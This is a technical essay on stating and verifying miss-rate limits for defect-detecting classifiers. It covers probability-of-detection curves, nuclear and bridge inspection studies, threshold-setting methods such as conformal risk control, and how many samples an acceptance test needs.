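A limit such as "miss at most 1% of defects" counts every missed defect equally. This can be badly misleading for cracks, because a short crack in a bridge may be harmless for years while a long one can make a girder fail. Two detectors that each miss 10 of 1,000 cracks both meet the limit, even if one misses the ten shortest cracks and the other misses the ten longest.

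Engineers who look for flaws in aircraft, bridges and reactors therefore state their requirements by flaw size. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, as a function of the flaw's size a. The miss rate for flaws of that size is 1 − POD(a), and the overall miss rate m is an average over all sizes:

m = Σ s(a) × [1 − POD(a)],

where s(a) is the share of flaws that have size a. The classifier on the invented vial line detects 99.9% of wide cracks and 91% of hairline cracks, which amounts to a POD curve with two points. With nine wide cracks for every hairline one, the formula gives the familiar miss rate of 1%. A new seal supplier may change the shares, but the two POD values still apply if the new cracks look like the old ones. They also show how much of the risk matters. If bacteria can enter only through wide cracks, just one of the ten yearly escapes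 is dangerous.

### Fitting the curve

To estimate a POD curve, engineers inspect specimens that contain flaws of known size. In the hit/miss method, they record only whether the inspection found each flaw. They then usually fit a logistic model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × ln a.

Here p is POD(a). The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%. If β₁ is positive, larger flaws are easier to find. The analysts choose the β₀ and β₁ that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. Every flaw helps determine the whole curve, so they do not need many flaws of each size, but the usual guidance is to use at least 60 in total.

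Some instruments produce a signal that grows with the flaw, such as the height of an echo. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, describe the standard method for such data. It fits a straight line to signal against size and assumes that individual signals scatter around the line in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If t is the detection threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

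POD(a) = 1 − Φ([t − (β₀ + β₁ × a)] / σ).

The POD is 90% at the flaw size whose average signal is 1.28σ above the threshold. A signal carries more information than a yes or no, and a US defence handbook, MIL-HDBK-1823A, recommends at least 40 flaws for this method. But neural network scores often violate the method's assumptions, because they are confined between 0 and 1 and do not scatter in a bell curve.

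Lowering the threshold raises the POD at every flaw size but also causes more false alarms. For this reason, Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the POD of two inspection methods unless their false alarm rates are the same.

### The 90/95 size and the rule of 29

Engineers often reduce the curve to one number, a90, which is the flaw size at which the POD reaches 90%. Because they estimate a90 from a limited set of flaws, they also calculate its upper 95% confidence bound, called a90/95. In Xia and colleagues' example of a bolt-hole inspection, a90 is 0.033 and a90/95 is 0.042 in the same unit of length. With four times as many cracks, the estimated curve would hardly move, but the gap between it and its confidence bound would roughly halve.

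Designers conventionally treat a90/95 as the largest flaw that might remain after an inspection. However, an inspection with a POD of 90% at that size misses one such flaw in ten, and it will miss some larger ones too.

An inspection can also demonstrate the 90/95 standard at a single flaw size, without fitting a curve, by finding 29 flaws of that size in 29 trials. If the true POD were only 90%, the chance of 29 hits in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, which is just below 5%. With 28 flaws it would be 0.052, slightly too high. An inspection that misses one flaw needs 46 trials to reach the same standard, and one that misses three needs 76.

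Good systems often fail under this rule. A system with a POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 flaws, and a system needs a POD of about 97.6% to have an even chance. The 29 flaws must also be different, since scanning one crack 29 times shows little about how well the system detects other cracks.

On the vial line, a POD of 90% would be far too low, because 100 cracked vials would pass inspection each year. Engineers can accept that POD for bridges and reactors because they inspect the same structure again, and a crack usually takes years to become dangerous.

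### How crack growth sets the required size

The flaw size that an inspection must detect depends on how fast flaws grow. The Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2016) starts from the acceptable defect size, the largest flaw that still leaves satisfactory safety margins. To get the detection target, engineers subtract the growth they expect between two inspections and, often, the uncertainty in measuring a flaw's depth.

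Suppose a pipe can safely operate with a crack 10 mm deep, cracks grow by 3 mm between inspections, and depth measurements are accurate to 2 mm. The detection target is then 5 mm. If the inspection can reliably find only cracks 6 mm or deeper, the operator can inspect more often, so that cracks grow less between inspections, or measure depth more accurately.

A crack just below the detection target may be missed, but it should still be within the acceptable size at the next inspection. This depends on the growth rate. If cracks grew by 6 mm between inspections instead of 3 mm, a crack 4.9 mm deep at one inspection would be 10.9 mm deep at the next.

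### A crack detector for steel bridges

*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* applies this method to a neural network. The researchers selected 239 photographs in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the crack's length, and kept them out of training. The network draws boxes around suspected cracks, and a box counts as a hit if it overlaps enough with one a person drew.

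The researchers set the decision threshold very low, at 0.01, because people can weed out the false alarms afterwards. At that threshold, the network made false detections in 20% of images and missed 10% of the cracks. With a in millimetres, the fitted curve is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −1.890 + 0.858 × ln a.

For a POD of 90%, the left side is ln 9, or 2.197. Therefore ln a = (2.197 + 1.890) / 0.858 = 4.764, and a is about 117 mm. This is a90, the best estimate before any confidence bound, so a90/95 would be larger.

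The researchers compared the network with two published curves for human inspectors. One comes from a US trial by Campbell and colleagues, and the other from a guideline by the engineering company DNV GL that combines data with expert opinion. The three formulas give these values:

| Crack length | Network | Inspectors in Campbell's trial | Inspectors in DNV GL's guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
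| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |
| Length at which POD is 90% | 117 mm | 139 mm | 372 mm |

The network's overall miss rate is 10%, but it misses about 48% of 10 mm cracks and about 5% of 300 mm cracks. It does better than both groups of inspectors on short cracks. It misses more cracks longer than 150 mm than the inspectors in Campbell's trial, and about ten times as many at 300 mm.

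This weakness matters because long cracks are the most dangerous, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Campbell's trial included no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so the 99.5% is an extrapolation. The network's figure also depends on the choice of formula, because a curve based on ln a approaches 100% very slowly. This one reaches 99% only at 1.9 metres. The researchers also suggest a physical explanation: a photograph of a long crack includes much of the surrounding structure, so the network may misclassify the crack as background.

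They also simulated inspections of bridges with different mixes of cracks and calculated what share of the total crack length each method would miss. In one mix with an average length of 118 mm, the network missed 9% and Campbell's inspectors missed 12%. When the average was 372 mm, with the same relative spread, the network missed 4% and the inspectors 2%. The better method therefore depends on how long a bridge's cracks are. The simulation did not count false alarms, and the methods may raise them at different rates.

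Camera distance matters as much as crack length. A second model in the study adds image resolution r, in pixels per millimetre:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −3.446 + 0.881 × ln a + 1.058 × ln r.

For a camera whose pixels each cover 0.125 mm of steel at a distance of 1 metre, this formula gives a 90% point of about 50 mm at that distance, 115 mm at 2 metres and 263 mm at 4 metres. A requirement to find cracks of a certain length therefore has to specify the camera and its greatest distance from the steel as part of the operational domain.

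The fitted curve can also help to set the time between inspections. Suppose cracks double in length every three years and become dangerous at 400 mm. A crack then takes 5.3 years to grow from 117 mm to 400 mm, so inspecting every 5.3 years ensures at least one inspection during that growth, with a POD of 90% or more. Halving the interval ensures at least two. By the second, the crack is at least 216 mm long and the POD is about 94% or more. If the two results were independent, the chance of missing the crack both times would be at most 0.6%, but both inspections may well miss a crack in the shadow of a bolt.

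### Cracks that inspectors had already marked

The bridge test included only cracks that an inspector had already found and marked. Cracks that inspectors overlooked are probably harder for a network to find as well.

Suppose inspectors find 62% of 50 mm cracks, as in Campbell's trial, and the network finds 81% of those but only half of the ones they overlook. Its POD for all 50 mm cracks would then be about 69%, which is still higher than the inspectors' POD. The network would match them even if it found only 30% of the cracks they overlooked. The selection could therefore make the network look much better than it is, even if the network does outperform inspectors on cracks of this length.

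The marks may also have helped the network. The full collection of photographs includes other images with inspectors' marks, and some in which inspectors had scraped off paint at the ends of a crack, so the network could have learned to associate these signs with cracks. The researchers could check this by editing the marks out of the test images and rerunning the network.

The photographers also knew where the cracks were, whereas a drone inspecting a bridge for the first time has to photograph all of it. The figure of 117 mm is therefore probably optimistic for an unmarked bridge. A fairer comparison would give inspectors and the network the same new photographs, including many without cracks, and examine the steel more closely to establish which cracks were present.

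### How the nuclear industry qualifies learned systems

Reactor operators rarely have enough flawed specimens to measure a full POD curve for every type of weld. *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), from the European nuclear inspection network ENIQ, therefore combines a technical justification with practical trials. The technical justification is a written case that the inspection can do its job, based on physics, simulations, laboratory work and past experience. In the practical trials, the inspection has to find flaws in specimens that resemble the real component. The inspection team knows where the flaws are in an open trial but not in a blind one.

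The specimens normally include "worst case" defects, the ones that experts judge hardest to find. If the inspection finds these, physical reasoning can show that it would find easier ones too. This approach, like other worst-case methods, needs a reliable ranking of flaws by how hard they are to find.

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13, adapts the method to machine learning models. The technical justification is expected to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. Flaw types that were scarce in the training data may count as worst-case defects, even if a person can see them easily. Developers must describe their training data, including any artificial examples, and show that the model works on flaws that were not in that data.

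For conventional inspections, ENIQ prefers open trials for equipment and procedures and uses blind trials mainly to assess people. For machine learning models, Recommended Practice 13 combines the two into a single blind trial, which keeps the test specimens independent of the model's development. The pass rule may require the system to find every flaw at or above the detection target. The trial can also include smaller flaws to show how much margin the system has.

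The model must be frozen before the trial. Developers may train a second copy on new inspection data, but operators cannot use its results until that copy has also been qualified. A certificate for equipment or a procedure can remain valid indefinitely if nothing changes, but any technical change has to go back to the qualification body.

Sweden used this approach at the Ringhals nuclear plant in 2025, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). EPRI, a US electricity research institute, helped develop the system, which screens ultrasonic scans of the openings in a reactor's lid. The model had to find every flaw in the blind specimens before any analyst could take the test with it, and it found them all. The article does not give the number of flaws, but if there were ten, a perfect score would show only that the POD was at least 74%, at 95% confidence.

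### What ultrasonic trials have measured

Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial model on ultrasonic scans of pipe welds for the US nuclear regulator. The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 hits out of 40. The 95% confidence bounds were 81% and 99%, so the trial did not demonstrate a POD of 90%. The model also made more false calls (about 47) than hits.

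Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that a later version found all the flaws but made even more false calls. A model that flagged every part of every weld would also find all the flaws. The results for both versions are overall rates for flaws of mixed sizes, so neither gives a POD curve.

An earlier trial produced a more impressive result from less evidence. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues gave a neural network and three experienced inspectors the same 200 images, 86 of which contained cracks. The network found every crack, including the smallest at 0.9 mm, and made no false calls. The inspectors' a90/95 values ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 mm.

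But the researchers made all 86 images from three real cracks in one pipe, by digitally rescaling the cracks and moving them to new positions. They made the network's training images from the same three cracks. The 86 hits therefore do not satisfy the rule of 29, which requires different cracks. Virkkunen and colleagues call three cracks clearly insufficient and do not expect the network to work on cracks in general.

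In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) scanned saw cuts in one steel plate with one kind of ultrasonic probe and trained a network on the scans. When they tested the network outside those conditions, on three other specimens scanned with a different kind of probe, it detected none of the flaws.

That result also weakens ENIQ's advice that operators monitor the false call rate as an early warning. ENIQ recommends this because sound material offers many more chances for error than rare flaws do. But in the trial with the different probe, the network made no false calls on those three specimens either, so an operator who watched only for a rise in false calls would have had no warning.

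### When cracks of the same size differ

A POD curve gives one detection probability for all flaws of a given size, so it averages over everything else that makes a flaw easy or hard to find. In one test with the original probe, Sun and colleagues used a plate with four saw cuts, each about 101 mm long and 29% of the plate's thickness in depth. The network flagged 91% to 94% of the images for three of the cuts, but only 54% for the fourth, which was inside the weld.

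A larger flaw can even be harder to detect than a smaller one. In a specimen whose cracks lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, the network flagged 16% of the images of the largest crack (70 mm long) and 54% of the images of the smallest (14 mm long). A trial that used only the smallest crack as its worst case would have missed the lower detection rate for the largest.

The average POD for cracks of the same size can mislead. Suppose every crack in one group has a POD of 90%, while in a second group of the same size cracks, nine out of ten have a POD of 99% and the tenth has a POD of 9%. The average is 90% in both groups, so a single inspection misses a tenth of the cracks in each. After three independent inspections, however, only 0.1% of the first group remain undetected, compared with 7.5% of the second. Frequent inspection makes a POD of 90% acceptable for growing cracks, but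 it does little to find cracks that are hard to detect.

Statisticians answer this objection with quantile POD, which is the POD that a chosen share of flaws of each size meet or exceed, rather than the average. If the share is 95%, the quantile POD is 90% for the first group and 9% for the second. Engineers can then require that 95% of the flaws of a given size have a POD of at least 90%.

To estimate it, they can add a term u to the logistic model for each flaw's own difficulty:

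ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × ln a + u.

They usually assume that u is normally distributed across flaws, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Setting u to −1.645τ gives the POD that 95% of flaws of a given size exceed. If a typical crack of some size has a POD of 98% and τ is 1.5, then 95% of cracks of that size have a POD above about 81%.

The calculation requires several inspections of each flaw, because a single round would give the same result for both groups in the example. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, collected such data by simulating X-ray images of 105 cracks in a weld and showing them to five people, twice each. Differences between cracks, rather than between people, caused most of the variation in the results. One reason is that a tight crack can go from obvious to invisible if the X-ray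 beam's angle changes by a few degrees.

To inspect a crack repeatedly with a frozen classifier, testers have to take new images of it from different angles and in different light. Quantile POD also depends on the assumed bell curve, which fits poorly if a few cracks are almost invisible and the rest are easy to detect. Testers should therefore individually examine any crack that the classifier keeps missing, whatever its size.

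## Choosing the decision threshold

A factory may state its limit as an overall miss rate or as a probability of detection at a given flaw size. Either way, it meets the limit by setting the decision threshold. Changing the threshold to miss fewer flaws also produces more false alarms.

Suppose the scores of good vials on the invented line follow a bell curve. The scores of cracked vials follow another of the same width, centred 4.65 standard deviations higher. A threshold halfway between the two centres gives the present error rates of 1% each, and other thresholds give other pairs:

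| Miss rate | False reject rate | Escapes a year | Good vials rejected a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13% | 50 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| 0.2% | 3.8% | 2 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.9% | 1 | 59,000 |

Preventing each further escape requires rejecting more good vials. Cutting escapes from 50 to 10 means rejecting about 220 additional good vials per escape prevented, and cutting them from 10 to 2 means rejecting about 3,500 per escape prevented. Preventing one of the last two means rejecting an additional 21,000.

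The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false reject rate on the horizontal axis and the share of defects detected on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect separation and 0.9995 for the vial classifier.

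### How a good area can hide a bad operating point

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of network intrusion detection, where operators can tolerate at most one false alarm per 10,000 harmless events, so 99.99% of the area is irrelevant to them.

For critical defects, the end of the ROC curve where misses are rare matters most, and a model with a higher AUC can be worse there. Consider two hypothetical models. Model A detects 98% of cracked vials without rejecting any good ones, but the other 2% are scored just like good vials. Its AUC is 0.99. To reduce misses to 1%, the factory would have to lower the threshold to the median score of the good vials and discard half of them. Model B's scores for good and cracked vials form two bell curves of equal width,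 with means three standard deviations apart. Its AUC is lower, at 0.983, but it reaches a 1% miss rate while rejecting only 25% of good vials, so it is the better model for this limit.

One remedy is to calculate the area only over the useful part of the curve. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) does this for the region where a classifier detects at least 90% of positive cases. A factory with a 1% limit on misses would need a much narrower region.

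Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, found a similar gap on real production images. Deng set each detector's threshold to keep false alarms below 10%. One detector had an average AUC of 0.974 but caught only 70.7% of small point defects. Across three divisions of the data, its AUC varied by about 0.006, while the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

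### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

If a company can put a price on both errors, it can calculate the cheapest threshold. Let p be the probability that an item is defective, given its image. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_reject. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > C_reject / (C_reject + C_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false reject, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. That ratio is realistic for the vial line, where a miss costs about 1,300 times as much as a false reject if each vial costs £15, each infection costs £2 million and one miss in 100 causes an infection.

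A threshold of 0.001 happens to equal the line's defect rate, so the factory should reject a vial if its image suggests that it is more likely than average to be cracked. This threshold lies halfway between the two bell curves, where misses and false rejects each cost about £150,000 a year. Lowering the miss rate to 0.2% would double the total annual cost from £300,000 to £600,000.

The cheapest threshold lets through ten escapes a year, but the company's target of one infection in 50 years allows only two. The cost rule would choose a miss rate of 0.2% only if a miss cost about 13,000 times as much as a false reject, which implies about £20 million per infection. A fixed limit on misses therefore also implies a price for harm, though nobody has to state it. The cost rule makes the price explicit, but it gives no protection if the price is too low. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in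 *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested the rule on 15 data sets, with the cost of a miss set at ten times that of a false alarm. On average, it left 20% of the rare cases undetected.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, not just scores that rank items correctly. A model is calibrated if, among the vials to which it gives a probability of 0.001, one in 1,000 is cracked. Neural networks are often miscalibrated. Engineers can correct the scores by fitting a curve that converts them into the defect frequencies observed on labelled items. But the correction is hard to check at such low probabilities, because 10,000 labelled vials with a score of 0.001 would include only about ten cracked ones.

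Calibration also depends on the mix of items in training. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust the threshold when the mix in use differs. If engineers train the vial model on equal numbers of good and cracked vials, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.001 that a vial on the line is cracked. Applying a threshold of 0.001 to the uncorrected output would reject about 20% of good vials.

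### Fixing the miss rate first

A company that has already derived a limit on misses can use it directly to choose the threshold. In Neyman-Pearson classification, engineers cap the rate of the more serious error and then minimize the rate of the other. They don't need to put a price on each error or have calibrated probabilities, because only the order of the scores matters.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a procedure that works with any classifier that outputs scores. Applied to defects, it has five steps:

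1. Divide the known defects at random into two halves, and train the classifier on one half together with the good items.
2. Score the n defects in the other half and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance V(k) that a threshold at the k-th lowest score has a true miss rate above the limit α.
4. Choose the highest k for which V(k) is no more than a small tolerance δ, such as 5%, and reject every item that scores at or above that threshold.
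5. Measure the false reject rate on good items, and accept it or improve the classifier.

The formula for the third step is

V(k) = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k − 1.

If the threshold is the k-th lowest score among n known defects, the chance that it is too high is the chance that fewer than k of those defects come from the lowest-scoring share α of all defects.

Suppose the vial company has set aside 1,000 cracked vials and wants a miss rate of at most 1%. V(5) is 2.9% and V(6) is 6.6%, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The classifier then misses four of the 1,000 vials, a measured rate of 0.4%. If the company instead allowed ten misses, a measured rate of exactly 1%, the true miss rate would exceed the limit 58% of the time. Tong and colleagues set the threshold by the measured rate alone on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%, and only about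 half of the classifiers met the limit.

The company needs at least 299 set-aside defects for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the lowest of their scores would not give 95% confidence that the limit is met. *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the procedure to several classes ranked by severity, each with its own limit, which would suit critical, major and minor defects.

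Engineers can also use this approach to limit false rejects, for which good items are plentiful, but this does not limit how many defects are missed. Deng set each threshold using 150 good images and a 10% limit on false rejects. False rejects averaged between 4.8% and 6.8%, but the share of point defects caught ranged from 9% to 71%, depending on the detector and the type of camera image.

### A limit that holds on average

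A company with fewer than 299 known defects can still set a threshold for a 1% limit if it accepts a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for missed defects, reduces to

(missed defects + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The company chooses the highest threshold that satisfies this condition on its n known defects. Adding 1 amounts to counting the next defect as a miss. With 99 known defects and no misses, the left side is 1/100, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 known defects.

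The rule works because a new defect from the same source as the 99 known ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. The classifier misses it only if its score is the lowest, and the chance of that is 1 in 100.

That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 defects that the company might have collected. The threshold it calculates from one set has its own true miss rate, which may be higher or lower. If 1,000 factories each calibrated a classifier this way, their miss rates would average 1%, but about 370 of those rates would be above 1% and about 50 would be above 3%.

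The table compares the two guarantees for the vial classifier. The last column gives the median false reject rate, assuming the two bell curves:

| Known defects | Guarantee | Threshold | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | On average | Lowest score | 37% | 1.4% |
| 299 | With 95% confidence | Lowest score | 5% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | On average | 10th-lowest score | 46% | 1.0% |
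| 1,000 | With 95% confidence | 5th-lowest score | 3% | 2.0% |

A factory that sets one threshold and keeps it for years should use the high-confidence version, because an unlucky calibration sample could leave its miss rate too high for that whole period. The average version suits a company that calibrates many lines and cares about their total missed defects. With the average version, collecting more defects for calibration brings a single line's true miss rate closer to 1%, but doesn't make it less likely to exceed 1%.

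Conformal risk control also covers errors of degree, such as the share of a growth's pixels that a medical model fails to mark. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps with a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The guarantee requires that the error never increase as the system flags more, which is true of the miss rate but not of total cost. The basic rule can fail badly for measures that break this condition, but *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of them.

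Whichever version a company uses, it should calibrate on defects alone. Singh and colleagues tested a related method, conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels for each case. They used records of Scania trucks in which 1.7% of cases were failures of the air pressure system, and aimed for sets that included the correct label 90% of the time. When they calibrated on all cases together, the sets included the correct label for only 0.8% of actual failures, because correct sets for the healthy trucks were enough to meet the overall target. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised this to 89.8%.

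### Results for fire alarms and oral cancer

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two public detectors on 4,306 photographs. Each detector draws boxes around suspected flames or smoke, and the most confident box gives the photograph its score. The two AUCs were almost the same, at 0.993 and 0.995. Sandireddy set thresholds by the average rule on half of the photographs, measured the errors on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random divisions:

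| Threshold | YOLOv8n misses | YOLOv8n false alarms | YOLOv5s misses | YOLOv5s false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Set for 10% misses | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Set for 5% misses | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Set for 1% misses | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

At the common default threshold of 0.5, one detector missed twice as many fires as the other. The right thresholds for a 5% error limit were about 0.28 and 0.42, and finding them required labelled photographs.

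The calibrated thresholds met every limit on average, but meeting the strictest one led to a false alarm rate of 9.2%. At that rate, a camera that checked one such photograph a minute would raise about 130 false alarms a day. As with Model A, the problem is at the low-miss end of the curve. YOLOv8n drew no box in some photographs of distant fires or thin smoke, so the threshold had to fall almost to zero before misses dropped to 1%.

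In *OraRefer*, a study of oral cancer screening, Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two guarantees on the same patients. They scored 714 people using photographs of their mouths and risk factors such as smoking. Of these, 381 had cancer or a disorder that can precede it, and the limit was missing at most 10% of them. The average version missed 36 patients (9.4%) and needlessly referred 69 of the 333 others. The high-confidence version missed 19 (5.0%) and needlessly referred 130. It missed far fewer than the limit allowed because each threshold was set using only about 60 known cases.

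### Sending the middle band to a slower inspection

A factory can let its classifier decline to judge some items, which is called a reject option or selective classification. The factory sets two thresholds. It passes items that score below the lower one, discards items that score above the upper one, and sends those in between to a slower and more reliable inspection.

The cost rule gives both thresholds. If a review costs C_review and never makes a mistake, it is cheaper than passing the item when p > C_review / C_miss, and cheaper than discarding it when p < 1 − C_review / C_reject. Suppose a leak test costs £1.50 per vial, a false reject £15 and a miss £15,000. The middle band then runs from 0.0001 to 0.9. With the two bell curves, the results for a year are:

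| | One threshold | Middle band with leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Vials tested for leaks | 0 | about 34,000 |
| Escapes | 10 | 2.4 |
| Good vials discarded | 9,990 | 9 |
| Total cost | £300,000 | £87,000 |

The same band would still save money if the leak test cost less than about £7.80 per vial. But about 350 of the tested vials are cracked. If the leak test missed 5% of them, total escapes would rise to about 20, twice as many as with a single threshold.

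Whether the scheme is practical depends on the width of the band. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a surface-defect classifier that sends an image to human review whenever its confidence is below 0.90. In a test on 270 images, it sent 237 (88%) to review. It misclassified only two images, both with confidence below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews, although the developers could know this only after the test.

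In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) tested a classifier on 266,170 reports of problems with medical devices. Leaving 10% of cases for review instead of classifying them automatically reduced the classification error on the rest by 48%. This figure combines all types of error, so a factory would have to measure separately how many of the remaining errors are misses.

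Mukherjee and colleagues set the band by error rates instead of costs. They aimed to send at most 5% of patients with disease straight to routine care on average, and the actual share was 5.1%. This required sending 39% of all patients to a clinician for review.

### Where the guarantees fail

The guarantees for misses assume that the known defects are separate cases, drawn from the same source as the defects that will occur in use. Repeated pictures of one object violate the first condition. *TRUST*, a study of breast cancer screening (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts each examination once, however many images it contains. One of its data sets has 337 images labelled as showing cancer, but they come from only 149 examinations. At 95% confidence, 149 examinations support a limit of about 2% at best, while 337 separate examinations could support a limit of 1%. Cracked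 vials from one bad batch of seals raise the same problem, because their cracks may all look alike.

The second assumption fails when conditions change, as happened when Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board models exceeded their 1% limit on later production data. Sandireddy's results do not show the effect of such a change, because both halves of the photographs came from the same collection.

Even when conditions don't change, the miss rate for one type of defect can exceed the limit, because the limit applies to all defects together. With a 5% limit on misses, Sandireddy's detectors missed more than 8% of photographs showing only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, found a wider gap on polyp images. Conformal risk control kept the average share of missed pixels at 8.3%, within the 10% limit, but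 the share in the worst group of images averaged 24.9%.

Setting the threshold on the test data also invalidates the guarantee. Pfab and Rothering criticise an earlier circuit-board study that reduced missed defects to zero with thresholds apparently chosen on the data used for evaluation. Any classifier, even one that assigns scores at random, will miss no test defects if engineers set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. With 50 test defects, the true miss rate would still average about 2% and could be 5%.

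The calculation assumes that the model was chosen beforehand, so trying several models on the calibration defects and keeping the one that looks best causes a milder version of the same error. The vial company therefore needs three separate sets of cracked vials: one to train the classifier, one to set the threshold, and one kept unused until the acceptance test.

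## How many samples an acceptance test needs

Once the vial company has trained its classifier and fixed the decision threshold, it needs an acceptance test, with a pass rule that the company sets before anyone sees a result. The simplest pass rule allows no failures. If the classifier's true miss rate is p and testers show it n different cracked vials, it catches them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most p, the company needs so many vials that a classifier exactly at the limit would pass no more than 1 time in 20:

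(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. The last column gives the number of vials the company must search to find n cracked ones, at one crack per 1,000 vials:

| Limit on the miss rate | Cracked vials needed, no misses allowed | 3/p | Vials to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 299,000 |
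| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 3 million |

The first row is the rule of 29 from crack inspection. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the approximation to a much stricter limit, 10⁻⁹, and calculates that a test would need three billion runs without a failure.

Only cases in which the error could happen count towards n. A miss can happen only on a defective vial, so the company can't count good vials when it tests the miss rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same rule to software that reads financial documents, where the 2,995 cases have to be critical fields, such as amounts.

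The line takes about three and a half months to fill 299,000 vials. The company can't use the classifier to pick out the cracked ones, because the test set would then contain no cracked vials that the classifier misses. Finding them with the leak test, at £1.50 a vial, would cost about £450,000. Good vials for testing the false reject rate are easier to collect, since the line fills 299 of them in under three hours.

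### Why a classifier must beat its limit to pass

The current vial classifier misses exactly 1% of cracked vials, so it meets a 1% limit. It would still fail the 299-vial test 95% of the time. A classifier with half that miss rate would fail 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier could miss only about 1 in 2,800 cracked vials, which is 1/28 of the limit.

The company can reduce this risk by testing more vials and allowing some misses. If the classifier misses k of n vials, the upper confidence bound U is the miss rate at which so few misses would have a probability of just 5%:

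Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

The classifier passes if U is no higher than the limit. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound. All four tests in the table show a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, so a classifier exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing any of them. Better classifiers have these chances:

| Cracked vials | Misses allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if 0.2% | Passes if 0.1% |
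|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that limits both the buyer's risk of accepting a bad classifier and the supplier's risk that a good one fails:

n ≥ [z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)².

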